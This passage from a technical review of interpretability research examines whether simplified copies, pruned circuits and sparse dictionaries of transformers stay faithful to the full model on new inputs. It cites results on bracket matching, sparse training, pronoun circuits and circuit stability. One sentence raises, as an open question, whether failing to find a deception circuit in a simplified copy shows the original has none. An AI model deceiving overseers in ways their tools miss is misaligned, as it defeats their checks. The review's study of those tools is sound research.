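A clustered copy uses k-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups and takes the average of each group as its centre. The copy replaces every key and query with the nearest centre, so it treats all vectors in a group as identical.

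A one-hot copy gives a weight of 1 to the position with the highest score and 0 to all others. It can be built without data, and it is sparse because the head's output depends on a single position.

### How closely the copies matched

Friedman and colleagues found that the simplified copies could match the original model closely on the training data. A researcher who tested only on that data could reasonably conclude that such a copy explains how the model matches brackets.

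The copies were less faithful on the tests of generalisation in both the bracket and code tasks. Friedman and colleagues plot the agreement for each test set without listing the values, so the direction of the gap is clearer than its exact size. In some cases the original model generalised and the copy did not, while in others the copy generalised better.

The second outcome is also a failure, even though the copy gets more answers right, because a faithful copy has to reproduce the original's mistakes. Suppose the original is 75% accurate on sequences deeper than any in training. A copy that made no mistakes on those sequences would match only 75% of the original's predictions and reproduce none of its errors. Anyone who used the copy to judge whether the original was safe to use on deep sequences would approve a model that fails a quarter of the time.

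Equal accuracy would not show that the copy is faithful either. If the copy was also 75% accurate but made mistakes on none of the same inputs, the two models would agree only half the time. Measuring faithfulness therefore requires comparing their predictions input by input.

### What the copies lose

SVD ranks directions by how much the keys and queries vary along them on the data used to make the copy. Suppose the vectors have two unrelated coordinates with variances of 1 and 0.01. A copy that keeps only the first loses about 1% of the total variance, and its outputs may be almost the same as the original model's. If the second coordinate also has a variance of 1 on unfamiliar inputs, the same copy loses half the variance. Similarly, if the groups in a clustered copy correspond to depths 1 to 10, the copy has to treat a bracket at depth 12 as if it were at one of those depths.

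*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which Lampinen also worked on, demonstrates this kind of loss directly in a small network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. When only two principal components of its activations were kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one. A direction with little variance can therefore carry information the model needs. *Representation biases* (2025) concludes from such results that studying the features that are easy to find gives some understanding, since they do play a causal role in the model's behaviour, but that researchers may miss other important features unless they already know what to look for.

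Low variance cannot be the whole explanation, because Friedman and colleagues found that even simplifications that make no direct use of data can be less faithful out of distribution. The one-hot copy shows how this could happen. If the correct bracket always scores 3 points higher than every other position, its weight in the original model is $e^3/(e^3+n)$, where $n$ is the number of other positions. That weight is 0.67 with 10 other positions but 0.25 with 60, so on a long sequence most of the head's output comes from other positions. The one-hot copy gives the correct bracket a weight of 1 at any length. It would keep working where the original might fail, and collecting more data would not fix this mismatch.

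These experiments used small models and mostly artificial data, and did not test the sparse explanations now common, such as pruned circuits and SAE latents. A low-rank copy keeps a few directions that each mix many neurons, whereas a pruned circuit keeps only a few of the model's parts. Pruned circuits can also generalise differently from their models, but these results don't establish that.

### Short programs that match on long inputs

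Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The researchers rewrote small trained transformers as programs in a version of RASP, then pruned the programs and replaced learned parts with simple standard operations where possible. Pruning reduced the program for one four-layer model, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, from 16,201,616 lines to three.

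An extraction counted as successful if the program matched the model's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. The models had trained on inputs shorter than 50 symbols, and the comparison used inputs of up to 150. On algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, extraction worked for every model that handled longer inputs. Models also handled longer inputs on 14 formal languages, and extraction worked for 9 of these. It failed for the models that could not handle longer inputs.

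One of the programs handles bracket sequences with a single type of bracket and a maximum depth of four. It averages over the sequence so far to get the frequencies of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The start marker occurs once, so the program can use its frequency to convert the other two back into counts. The program allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if any are open, and the end of the sequence if none are. This task is easier than the one Friedman and colleagues used, because with one type of bracket the model only has to count.

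However, the extraction also used inputs longer than those the model was trained on, up to 150 symbols. The program's match on these inputs therefore does not show that an explanation found on short inputs carries over to long ones. When the researchers matched programs to models on the training lengths alone, they could also extract programs from some of the models that failed on longer inputs. They warn that such a program might not match its model beyond the training lengths, the same problem that Friedman and colleagues found. The match on long inputs does show that a short description can be faithful across a wide range of inputs, at least for small models that have learned a general rule.

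### Larger language models

Low-rank copies of attention are less exact in large models even without a change of data. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) approximated single heads in Llama, Gemma and OLMo models with rank-one versions. On held-out prompts, the three most heavily weighted positions in the copy and the original overlapped by 75% to 83%. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) measured the error at higher ranks in five models. The median difference in weights was equivalent to moving 16% to 23% of a position's attention elsewhere at rank 10, and 3% to 7% at rank 40. Each approximation was computed from the text it was tested on, so these errors don't include any loss from a change of data.

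Balancing brackets also gets harder for larger models as the number of parentheses grows. *Failure by Interference* (2025) looked for the attention heads that models need to balance one, two, three or four parentheses, counting a head separately at each position. In GPT-2 Small, a single head recovered over 90% of the model's performance with one or two parentheses, as long as all the feed-forward layers were kept. With three, it took 1,264 heads. An explanation based on the easier cases would have missed nearly all of them. The growth was much smaller in Llama2-7b, from 9 heads to 50. The study searched for a new circuit for each number of parentheses, so it did not test how well a circuit found on an easier case works on a harder case.

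In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how new data affects sparse explanations. They used SAEs and transcoders, which both describe activations with a dictionary of learned directions. Transcoders differ from SAEs in that they predict a layer's output from its input. Lim and colleagues argue that a change in the data rotates the main directions of the activations while the dictionary stays fixed.

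They measured the mismatch by comparing two subspaces, one spanned by the dictionary's $r$ main directions and the other by the $r$ main directions of the new activations. If $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ are the projections onto them, the mismatch is $\Delta=\|\Pi_{\text{new}}-\Pi_{\text{dec}}\|_F$, the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. They proved that

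$$\frac{\lambda_r-\lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2\;\le\;\text{extra loss}\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2,$$

where $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d$ are the average squared sizes of the new activations along their own main directions. The extra loss is how much more of the activations the dictionary's subspace misses than the best subspace of the same size would. With two dimensions and $r=1$, the bounds coincide. If $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=0.01$, a rotation of 30 degrees gives $\Delta^2=0.5$ and an extra loss of about 0.25, a quarter of the total.

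To repair the mismatch, they rotated the dictionary towards the new directions and refitted it on about 2,000 unlabelled activations, leaving each latent's activation unchanged. They then removed the 32 most important latents and measured how much the model's score for its answer fell. A larger fall means the explanation includes parts that matter more. For a GPT-2 Small transcoder on prompts designed to induce false statements, this measure rose from 0.737 to 0.963. For an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, it rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

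On one GPT-2 prompt where the next word was "American", the three leading latents together favoured unrelated words over nationalities, according to the old dictionary. According to the adapted dictionary, the same latents favoured nationalities. So even when the active latents are the same, an explanation can be wrong about what they do.

Rotation alone is not enough, though. In the GPT-2 test, it reduced the mismatch to zero but lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.44, while refitting without rotation raised the score to 0.85. The theorem concerns how much of the activations the dictionary can represent, which is evidently different from identifying which latents affect the output. The comparisons also show that adapting the dictionary helps on new data, but they don't measure how much faithfulness the old dictionary had lost.

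*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proved bounds on how far interpretable networks can differ from the parts of language models they replace. The gap was substantial in every layer, although training the replacements with these bounds in mind reduced it by 90%. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists the problem as open. It raises the question of whether researchers who find no circuit for deception in a simplified copy can conclude that the original has none. One remedy it suggests is the interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

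### Using a known mechanism to predict failures

Explanations tested by such interventions can be useful on unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used such explanations to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. They first located the part of the activations that carries a key variable, such as whether a price lies above a lower bound. For each new prompt, they copied that part into runs on familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the model then gave the answers that the copied value should produce, they predicted that it would answer the new prompt correctly.

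The table compares this method with the best of the confidence scores computed from the model's output probabilities. The figures are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before → after | Confidence score | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Who receives the object? Names in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
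| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompts | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.860 |

The interventions gave the best predictions in 8 of the 10 tests. This is consistent with the bracket results, because the method runs the full model rather than a simplified copy. It uses the explanation to check whether a known mechanism is still operating, which can reveal failures that a copy would miss. The changes to the inputs were also fairly mild, since they altered details such as wording or currency but kept the task the same. The interventions' advantage was largest on tasks whose mechanism researchers already understood well, and small on the multiple-choice questions, which range from law to algebra and share little besides their format.

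## Transformers trained with few weights, and the circuits pruned from them

Friedman and colleagues simplified transformers after training and found that the simplified copies could be misleading on unfamiliar inputs. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers to be easier to read from the start, with nearly all the weights set to zero. They then pruned these models to find the circuit behind each of several simple tasks. A replication in early 2026 also found small, readable circuits, but many of them worked differently from the model they came from.

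### How the training and pruning work

The models are small transformers that predict the next token (a word, symbol or fragment) in Python code. After each training step, the program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. It keeps every weight at first, then lowers the share it keeps over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero.

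An SAE makes each feature rarely active, but many features may still affect one another. Setting most weights to zero guarantees that most parts of the network have no direct connection to each other. A short post by one of the developers, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls this the big advantage of weight-sparse training.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to work out whether a variable holds a set or a string, and so whether `.add` or `+=` should follow its name. For each task they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it. Every node $i$ has a mask $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes, and pruning replaces its activation $x_i$ with

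$$m_i x_i+(1-m_i)\,\bar x_i,$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the node's average activation over the training text. An optimiser looks for the masks that minimise

$$\text{task loss}+c\sum_i m_i,$$

where $c$ is a penalty per node. The same masks apply to every prompt and every position in it. The search usually aims for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86 for the correct token. Apart from a final rescaling of the output, pruning leaves the weights as they were.

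Mean ablation replaces a node's activation with its average instead of zero. If a node's activation is always close to 5, later layers may depend on it as a constant. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only the variation from prompt to prompt.

### The circuit that closes strings

A Python string has to close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. In one task, the string follows an opening parenthesis, so it begins with the token `("` or `('`, and the model has to choose the matching end.

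The circuit does this in two steps. In the first layer, one neuron is positive on both opening tokens, so it detects quotes. Another is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so it records the type of quote. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the last position is a constant positive number, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type to that position. The model then predicts a double quote if the value is positive and a single quote if it is negative.

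The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including those nine, so they also take part in other computations. Gao and colleagues found that some but not all of the circuit's nodes had the same meaning throughout the training text. To test whether the query is constant, they fixed it at one value on all of that text, which raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as zeroing the head's output did.

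None of these steps tracks which opening quote came last. If the prompt contained an earlier string in the other kind of quotes, the circuit would presumably mix the two types. The full model might still handle such a prompt correctly using parts that pruning removed, so such prompts would be a good test of whether the explanation extends beyond the task.

### Size, necessity and cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average. Ablating only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

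A circuit can pass both tests and still be unfaithful, because its nodes may behave differently in the full model than in the pruned one.

The bracket-counting circuit provides better evidence. Its averaging step explained the model's errors on long lists, which dense models of similar ability made too. Gao and colleagues also predicted from the circuit that a stray opening bracket in a comment would make the model close a simple list as if it were nested, and the full model did make this mistake. A small circuit thus let them correctly predict errors on inputs unlike those used to find it. But they had spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, removing leftover nodes and checking what the remaining nodes did, so this success is weaker evidence about circuits taken straight from the pruning program.

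With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors handle solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered nonzero entries. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect to train frontier models this way. In a summary of the work, they describe their main goal as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

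### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

To learn about existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected the two with bridges. A bridge is a pair of learned maps, one from the dense model's activations to the sparse model's at the same depth and one back. The training loss penalises errors in these maps. It also penalises differences from the dense model's output when a run begins in one model, passes through a bridge and finishes in the other.

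They then changed one activation in the sparse model and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. When they changed the channel that records the type of quote, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In another task, changing a channel that marks lines ending in a colon, such as `while True:`, made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, though the effect was weaker.

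In these tests, the directions found with the bridge influence the dense model's answer, but the dense model may not reach that answer by the same steps as the sparse model. Two different algorithms could both store the type of quote and change their output when someone edits it. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate an existing weight matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices, rather than training a second model. They choose $A$ and $B$ to minimise the average of $\|hW-hAB\|^2$ over a sample of activations $h$, and treat each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ as one unit. In models of up to 27 billion parameters, the resulting circuits generally needed fewer connections than those from competing methods at equal accuracy. In the largest model, the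 researchers replaced only one matrix.

Like Friedman and colleagues' low-rank copies, this objective may give poor approximations of directions that rarely occur in the sample. Yan and colleagues also have a version that uses no data and weights all directions equally. They scored each circuit against the simplified model instead of the original, so high sufficiency doesn't by itself show that the circuit matches the original.

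### The replication

In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer transformers trained on simple English stories. In the sparse models, between 1 in 500 and 1 in 64 weights were nonzero. On two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller than on the pronoun tasks.

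The circuits looked interpretable. To check whether they were faithful, Drori first tried pruning for a nonsense task. The ordinary task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and the same sentence about Mia with "she". In the nonsense version, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right word over 95% of the time. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring, but a method that describes what a model does should not find a small, accurate circuit for something the model doesn't do.

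Pruning can find such a circuit because it has so many sets of nodes to choose from. With 10,000 nodes, there are more than $10^{87}$ sets of 30. Suppose that after a male name one node raises the score of "is" by 4 and another lowers it by 4. The two cancel in the full model, but if pruning keeps only the first, the circuit predicts "is". Drori also cites earlier work in which masking alone made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks.

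Even circuits for real tasks could work differently from the full model. In one pronoun circuit, information about the name passes through a single attention head. In the full model, that head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every position. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

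The two mechanisms should behave differently on long prompts. When attention is spread equally over the tokens, the name gets a weight of $1/n$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens, which falls from 0.125 for 8 tokens to about 0.017 for 60. But the full model can keep most of its attention on the name. Drori did not test longer prompts, but this circuit would be a poor guide to how the model handles them.

Some nodes changed meaning altogether between the pruned circuit and the full model. One was negative on female names in the pruned circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another separated questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not show whether the sentence was a question. A researcher who looked only at the pruned circuit would have mislabelled these nodes.

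Drori also ranked nodes by how much removing each one from the full model hurt performance on the task, and many of the top 20 were missing from the circuits. This is weaker evidence because, as Drori points out, those nodes may only keep activations within their normal range.

### The test on same-gender prompts

The clearest test of generalisation used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the correct pronoun matches the first name. Drori pruned on prompts whose two names had opposite genders, so two rules could produce the right answer.

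| First name | Second name | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him |
| Rita | Alex | her | her |
| Leo | Peter | him | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | him |

In the first two rows, as in the pruning prompts, the names have opposite genders. The opposite of the second name's gender is then the first name's gender, so the rules always agree, however many such prompts are used. The last two rows, where the names have the same gender, show which rule a circuit follows.

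With "him" and "her" as the only options, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender prompts. A model that relied on the second name alone would be wrong on nearly all the same-gender prompts, so this one must mainly use the first name.

Drori then ran pruning 100 times on this model with different random starting masks and data orders. In 77 runs, the circuit reached a loss below 0.15 on the opposite-gender prompts. Many of these 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. Guessing would have given 0.5, so these circuits consistently followed the wrong rule. Other runs with the same settings gave circuits that behaved quite differently on same-gender prompts.

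Pruning only removes nodes, so where did the wrong rule come from? The full model may contain a weak version of it. Suppose the first rule adds $a$ to the log-odds of the pronoun it favours and the second adds $b$. The model's two scores then give roughly

$$a+b=\ln\frac{0.89}{0.11}\approx 2.09,\qquad a-b=\ln\frac{0.81}{0.19}\approx 1.45,$$

so $a\approx1.77$ and $b\approx0.32$. This treats an average as if it held for every prompt, and the drop from 89% to 81% could have other causes. But it shows that a model could depend mostly on the first name and still contain the parts for the other rule.

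On its own, a contribution of 0.32 gives the right pronoun a probability of only 0.58. It would have to be nearly six times as large to reach a loss of 0.15, so something in the pruned circuit would have to amplify it.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation in a transformer divides the activations by their typical size. Pruning removes most of the nodes that contribute to those activations, so their typical size shrinks and the division amplifies what remains. A pruned circuit can then give a confident answer from a signal that was weak in the full model.

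Drori tested this by recording the numbers the full model divides by and using the same ones in the pruned circuit. The circuits became much larger at a given loss, which suggests that amplification had made them look too small. The circuits also did better on same-gender prompts in the model from the gender test, but worse in a smaller model. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task, then used them for all 100 runs, so either result may partly reflect a lucky or unlucky choice of settings.

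*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) used a similar correction to study image classifiers. Zhang set 70% or 90% of a trained vision transformer's weights to zero, then retrained the rest to recover accuracy. For each of 100 image classes, such as the American alligator, Zhang looked for the nodes needed to reproduce the model's own decisions about that class, including its mistakes. The correction stopped layer normalisation from amplifying the remaining nodes. Zhang then compared circuits that agreed with their models equally well.

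Under these conditions, the sparse models' circuits had no fewer nodes. A circuit in the dense model used 15% of the nodes on average, and the circuits in the sparse models used 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. The sparse circuits contained about a third or a ninth as many weights, depending on how much Zhang had pruned, but only because the whole model had fewer weights.

This is a reason to be cautious about the 16-fold figure, since Gao and colleagues measured circuit size mainly by counting edges, and a sparse model has fewer edges between any given set of nodes. That can't be the whole explanation, however, because Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on the pronoun tasks. Zhang's models were also far less sparse and became sparse only after training. A network that is sparse for much of its training may develop a different structure.

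### Is pruning or sparse training at fault?

Drori blames the pruning method and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. The nonsense circuit supports this view, since pruning selected its nodes without retraining the model. But the main evidence that sparse models are easier to interpret is the size of their pruned circuits. If pruning can find small circuits that misrepresent the model, researchers need to measure the advantage again with a more faithful method, as Drori suggests.

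The replication also removes nodes differently from the original, so its rate of unfaithful circuits may not apply to the original circuits. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, but later wrote that mean ablation might have been more faithful. With mean ablation, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed around 100 nodes. This surprised a researcher in the replies, who had generally found that mean ablation gives smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues, who used mean ablation, acknowledge that it is an imperfect test. Early on, they found it much harder to preserve performance when they filled removed nodes with values from random text.

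Another reply proposed a stricter test. Researchers could remove random combinations of the nodes outside the circuit, or let an adversary choose the most damaging combination, instead of removing all of them at once. In the earlier example, pruning kept a node that adds 4 to the score of "is" and deleted one that subtracts 4. An adversary could make the circuit fail by putting the second node back.

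Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built a method around this idea. They split a model's weight matrices into many simple components and train a second network to estimate which of them matter for each input. Removing any combination of the other components, fully or partly, should leave the model's output unchanged. Full removals alone give $2^n$ combinations for $n$ such components, so the researchers use an optimiser to search for the most harmful combinations.

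They applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. In a post about the work, Bushnaq and colleagues report that the adversary seemed important for finding the components that matter, and they think this casts doubt on the circuits found by most other methods. But strictness can make a method match the model less closely. When Yan and colleagues used the original version of this method to replace single matrices, it matched the model too poorly for them to compare its circuits with the others.

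A stricter ablation test may also miss the problem in the gender test, because both rules give the same answer on every opposite-gender prompt. Restoring the nodes for the correct rule would therefore not reveal that a circuit follows the wrong one. Comparing the circuit's exact probabilities with the model's might help. Adding same-gender prompts would be simpler, but researchers would first have to think of including them.

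### Comparing circuits between models

Researchers who agree on a circuit for each model still have to decide how to compare the circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied this with transformers at five levels of sparsity, from dense to 90% zero weights. The models learned to choose the next step in short logical proofs. Sheng and Fu generated the proofs from fixed rules, so they knew which tasks combined which simpler ones.

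They first asked whether a dense model and a 75% sparse one used the same attention heads. For each model they listed the ten heads with the most connections in the circuit, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The ratio averaged 0.666, about the same as if the lists shared eight heads, which looks like strong evidence of a common mechanism.

However, many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, so it tended to fill both lists with the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were unchanged. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was 0.163, against 0.155 expected by chance. At the other sparsity levels, the overlap between groups was above chance, so the models may have shared some structure.

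Repeating the extraction on the same model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80 between groups of connections. For the 75% sparse model, random selections of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77, so a high overlap score is little evidence of reliability unless it is compared with a random baseline.

Some findings were more robust. Sheng and Fu took the circuits for combined tasks in the 75% sparse model and removed the nodes that did not appear in the circuits for the simpler tasks. Accuracy on the combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. The removed nodes therefore matter more for combining steps than for the steps themselves. Low overlap between two models' circuits doesn't prove the models work differently, because pruning a single model repeatedly can give different circuits, as the gender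 test showed.

### What single weights do

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested sparse models without pruning them to a circuit. They removed one weight at a time from the full model and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model then used those places to write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".

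To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back. This share is the recovery. They then did the reverse, restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply, to get the inverse. The score is

$$\min(\text{recovery},\;1-\text{inverse}).$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it where the rule applies undoes 0.00036 of this and restoring it elsewhere undoes 0.00004, the recovery is 0.9, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A weight was counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all positions. The limit excludes rules that apply almost everywhere.

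They selected the best rule on one text and tested it on others. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. For the stricter test, a weight's average score over ten new texts had to be reliably high.

| Model | One new text | Ten new texts, stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 9.0 | 1.5 |
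| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0 | 0.4 |

A conference abstract of the work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports results of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones on one text. The stricter test lowers all the figures but makes the relative difference much larger. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Pythia-70m was trained on much more varied text, so sparsity isn't the only difference between it and the sparse models.

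These results support the view that sparse training helps even if pruning is unreliable. Each test changes a single weight in an otherwise complete model, so it can't create a new mechanism by deleting thousands of nodes whose effects used to cancel out. Choosing the best of 100 rules could still favor rules that fit by chance, but testing on new text guards against that.

Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages by up to about 30 points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so the test misses weights that respond to meaning or to something much earlier in the text. A successful rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it computes. In one neuron that responds to numbers, for example, different incoming weights matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

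All the test texts came from the same distribution as the text used to write the rules. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also ran Gao and colleagues' model on other text, and its loss rose from 2.34 on Python code to 3.70 on English stories. They did not check whether the rules still held on the other text. For example, a rule about the word `import` could easily fail in a story about trade.

In dense models, single weights may be the wrong unit to study. Bushnaq and colleagues found more readable components by splitting whole weight matrices. One component is active on verbs such as "is" and "seems", and matters mostly when "it" or "there" comes before them. It works with another component to detect phrases such as "it is", but the pair also links verbs to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

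## Circuits that change when the example set changes

Drori's pruning runs produced different circuits when only the random seed and data order changed. The choice of examples also affects the circuit. To find a circuit, researchers collect prompts or images that represent a behaviour, but they could reasonably have collected different ones. If the model has one mechanism for the behaviour, both sets should lead to roughly the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

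### Overlap between circuits from different samples

One of their tasks was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a ball to" and should continue with "Tom". In another, Greater-Than, it has to name a year later than the one in the prompt.

The search scores each edge by how much the model's answer changes when that edge carries the value it would have had on an altered prompt, such as one with different names. It averages the scores over all prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges. Exact scores are slow to compute, so most searches estimate them from gradients.

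Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples. Each sample draws as many prompts as the original set contains, at random and with replacement, so it leaves out about 37% of the original prompts. In a separate test, they paraphrased the prompts. Like Sheng and Fu, they measured overlap by dividing the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one.

| Model and task | Overlap, resampled prompts | Overlap, paraphrased prompts |
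|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.85 |

Paraphrasing changed the circuits less than drawing a new sample did. Averaged over these five cases, the overlap is 0.80 with paraphrasing and 0.43 with resampling. Circuits of equal size would share about 89% and 60% of their edges at those values. The resampling average rises to 0.56 when it includes a third task, which was not paraphrased.

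The comparison is imperfect because the circuits also differed in quality. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits from resampled prompts gave a different answer from the model on 66% of inputs, compared with 16% for those from paraphrased prompts. Some of the instability may therefore come from searches that never found an adequate circuit. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8. Only one of the eight model-task combinations in their results meets this standard.

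Circuits change partly because an edge matters more on some prompts than on others. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often about half its mean. With a common gradient-based estimate, it was often larger than the mean. The search keeps edges that score above a cut-off and drops the rest, so a small error in a score can change the circuit. If the standard deviation equals the mean and the search averages over 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 10% of the mean. An edge whose true score is 10% above the cut-off will then fall below it in nearly one sample in five.

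Changing the search settings had a similar effect. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of seven versions of the search gave circuits that disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of inputs, but one of those six had an overlap of only 0.086 with the group's most typical circuit. As with the economic predictors, similar performance did not determine which parts belonged in the model. Méloux and colleagues caution that this instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct, since more data or better estimates might remove some of it.

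### How the ablation changes the score

One response would be to keep whichever circuit best matches the model. But Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the usual measure of that match depends heavily on how researchers carry out the ablation. Their main example was an IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand in GPT-2 Small. The measure is

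$$100\times\frac{\text{score of the right name}-\text{score of the wrong name, circuit only}}{\text{score of the right name}-\text{score of the wrong name, full model}}.$$

Researchers have to decide whether to ablate nodes or edges, whether to replace their activations with averages or with activations from another prompt, and whether to do so at every word. Wang and colleagues reported 87%, but other reasonable choices gave values above 100% or below 0%. The combination that best fits the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it gave a median well above 100%.

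The score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 100%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. The first figure suggests a perfect match, although the circuit differs from the model on both prompts. Miller and colleagues found that errors also cancelled in the real circuit, which matched the model fairly well on average but not on many individual prompts.

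They call the measure faithfulness, as most of the literature does, but it measures how much of the model's performance the circuit recovers. A circuit that scores 150% favors the right answer more strongly than the model does, so it is not faithful in the sense used here.

A toy transformer shows why no single ablation is correct for every purpose. The model computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries only character positions, which are the same for every input. If researchers replace that edge's value with its value from another input, nothing changes, so the edge seems unnecessary. If they replace it with zero, the model lacks the position information it needs and fails. The two ablations define different tasks, one of which treats the positions as given. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit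 and to search for it, all three search methods they tested found it perfectly.

### Keeping the components that recur

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a remedy for the dependence on examples. Their method works with any search that takes a set of examples and returns a circuit:

1. Delete each example with a fixed probability $p$, independently of the others.
2. Run the search on the examples that remain, and record which components it selects.
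3. Repeat this many times, usually 1,000.
4. Keep a component if the search selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of runs, and reject it if the search leaves it out in more than a share $\tau$. Abstain on the rest.

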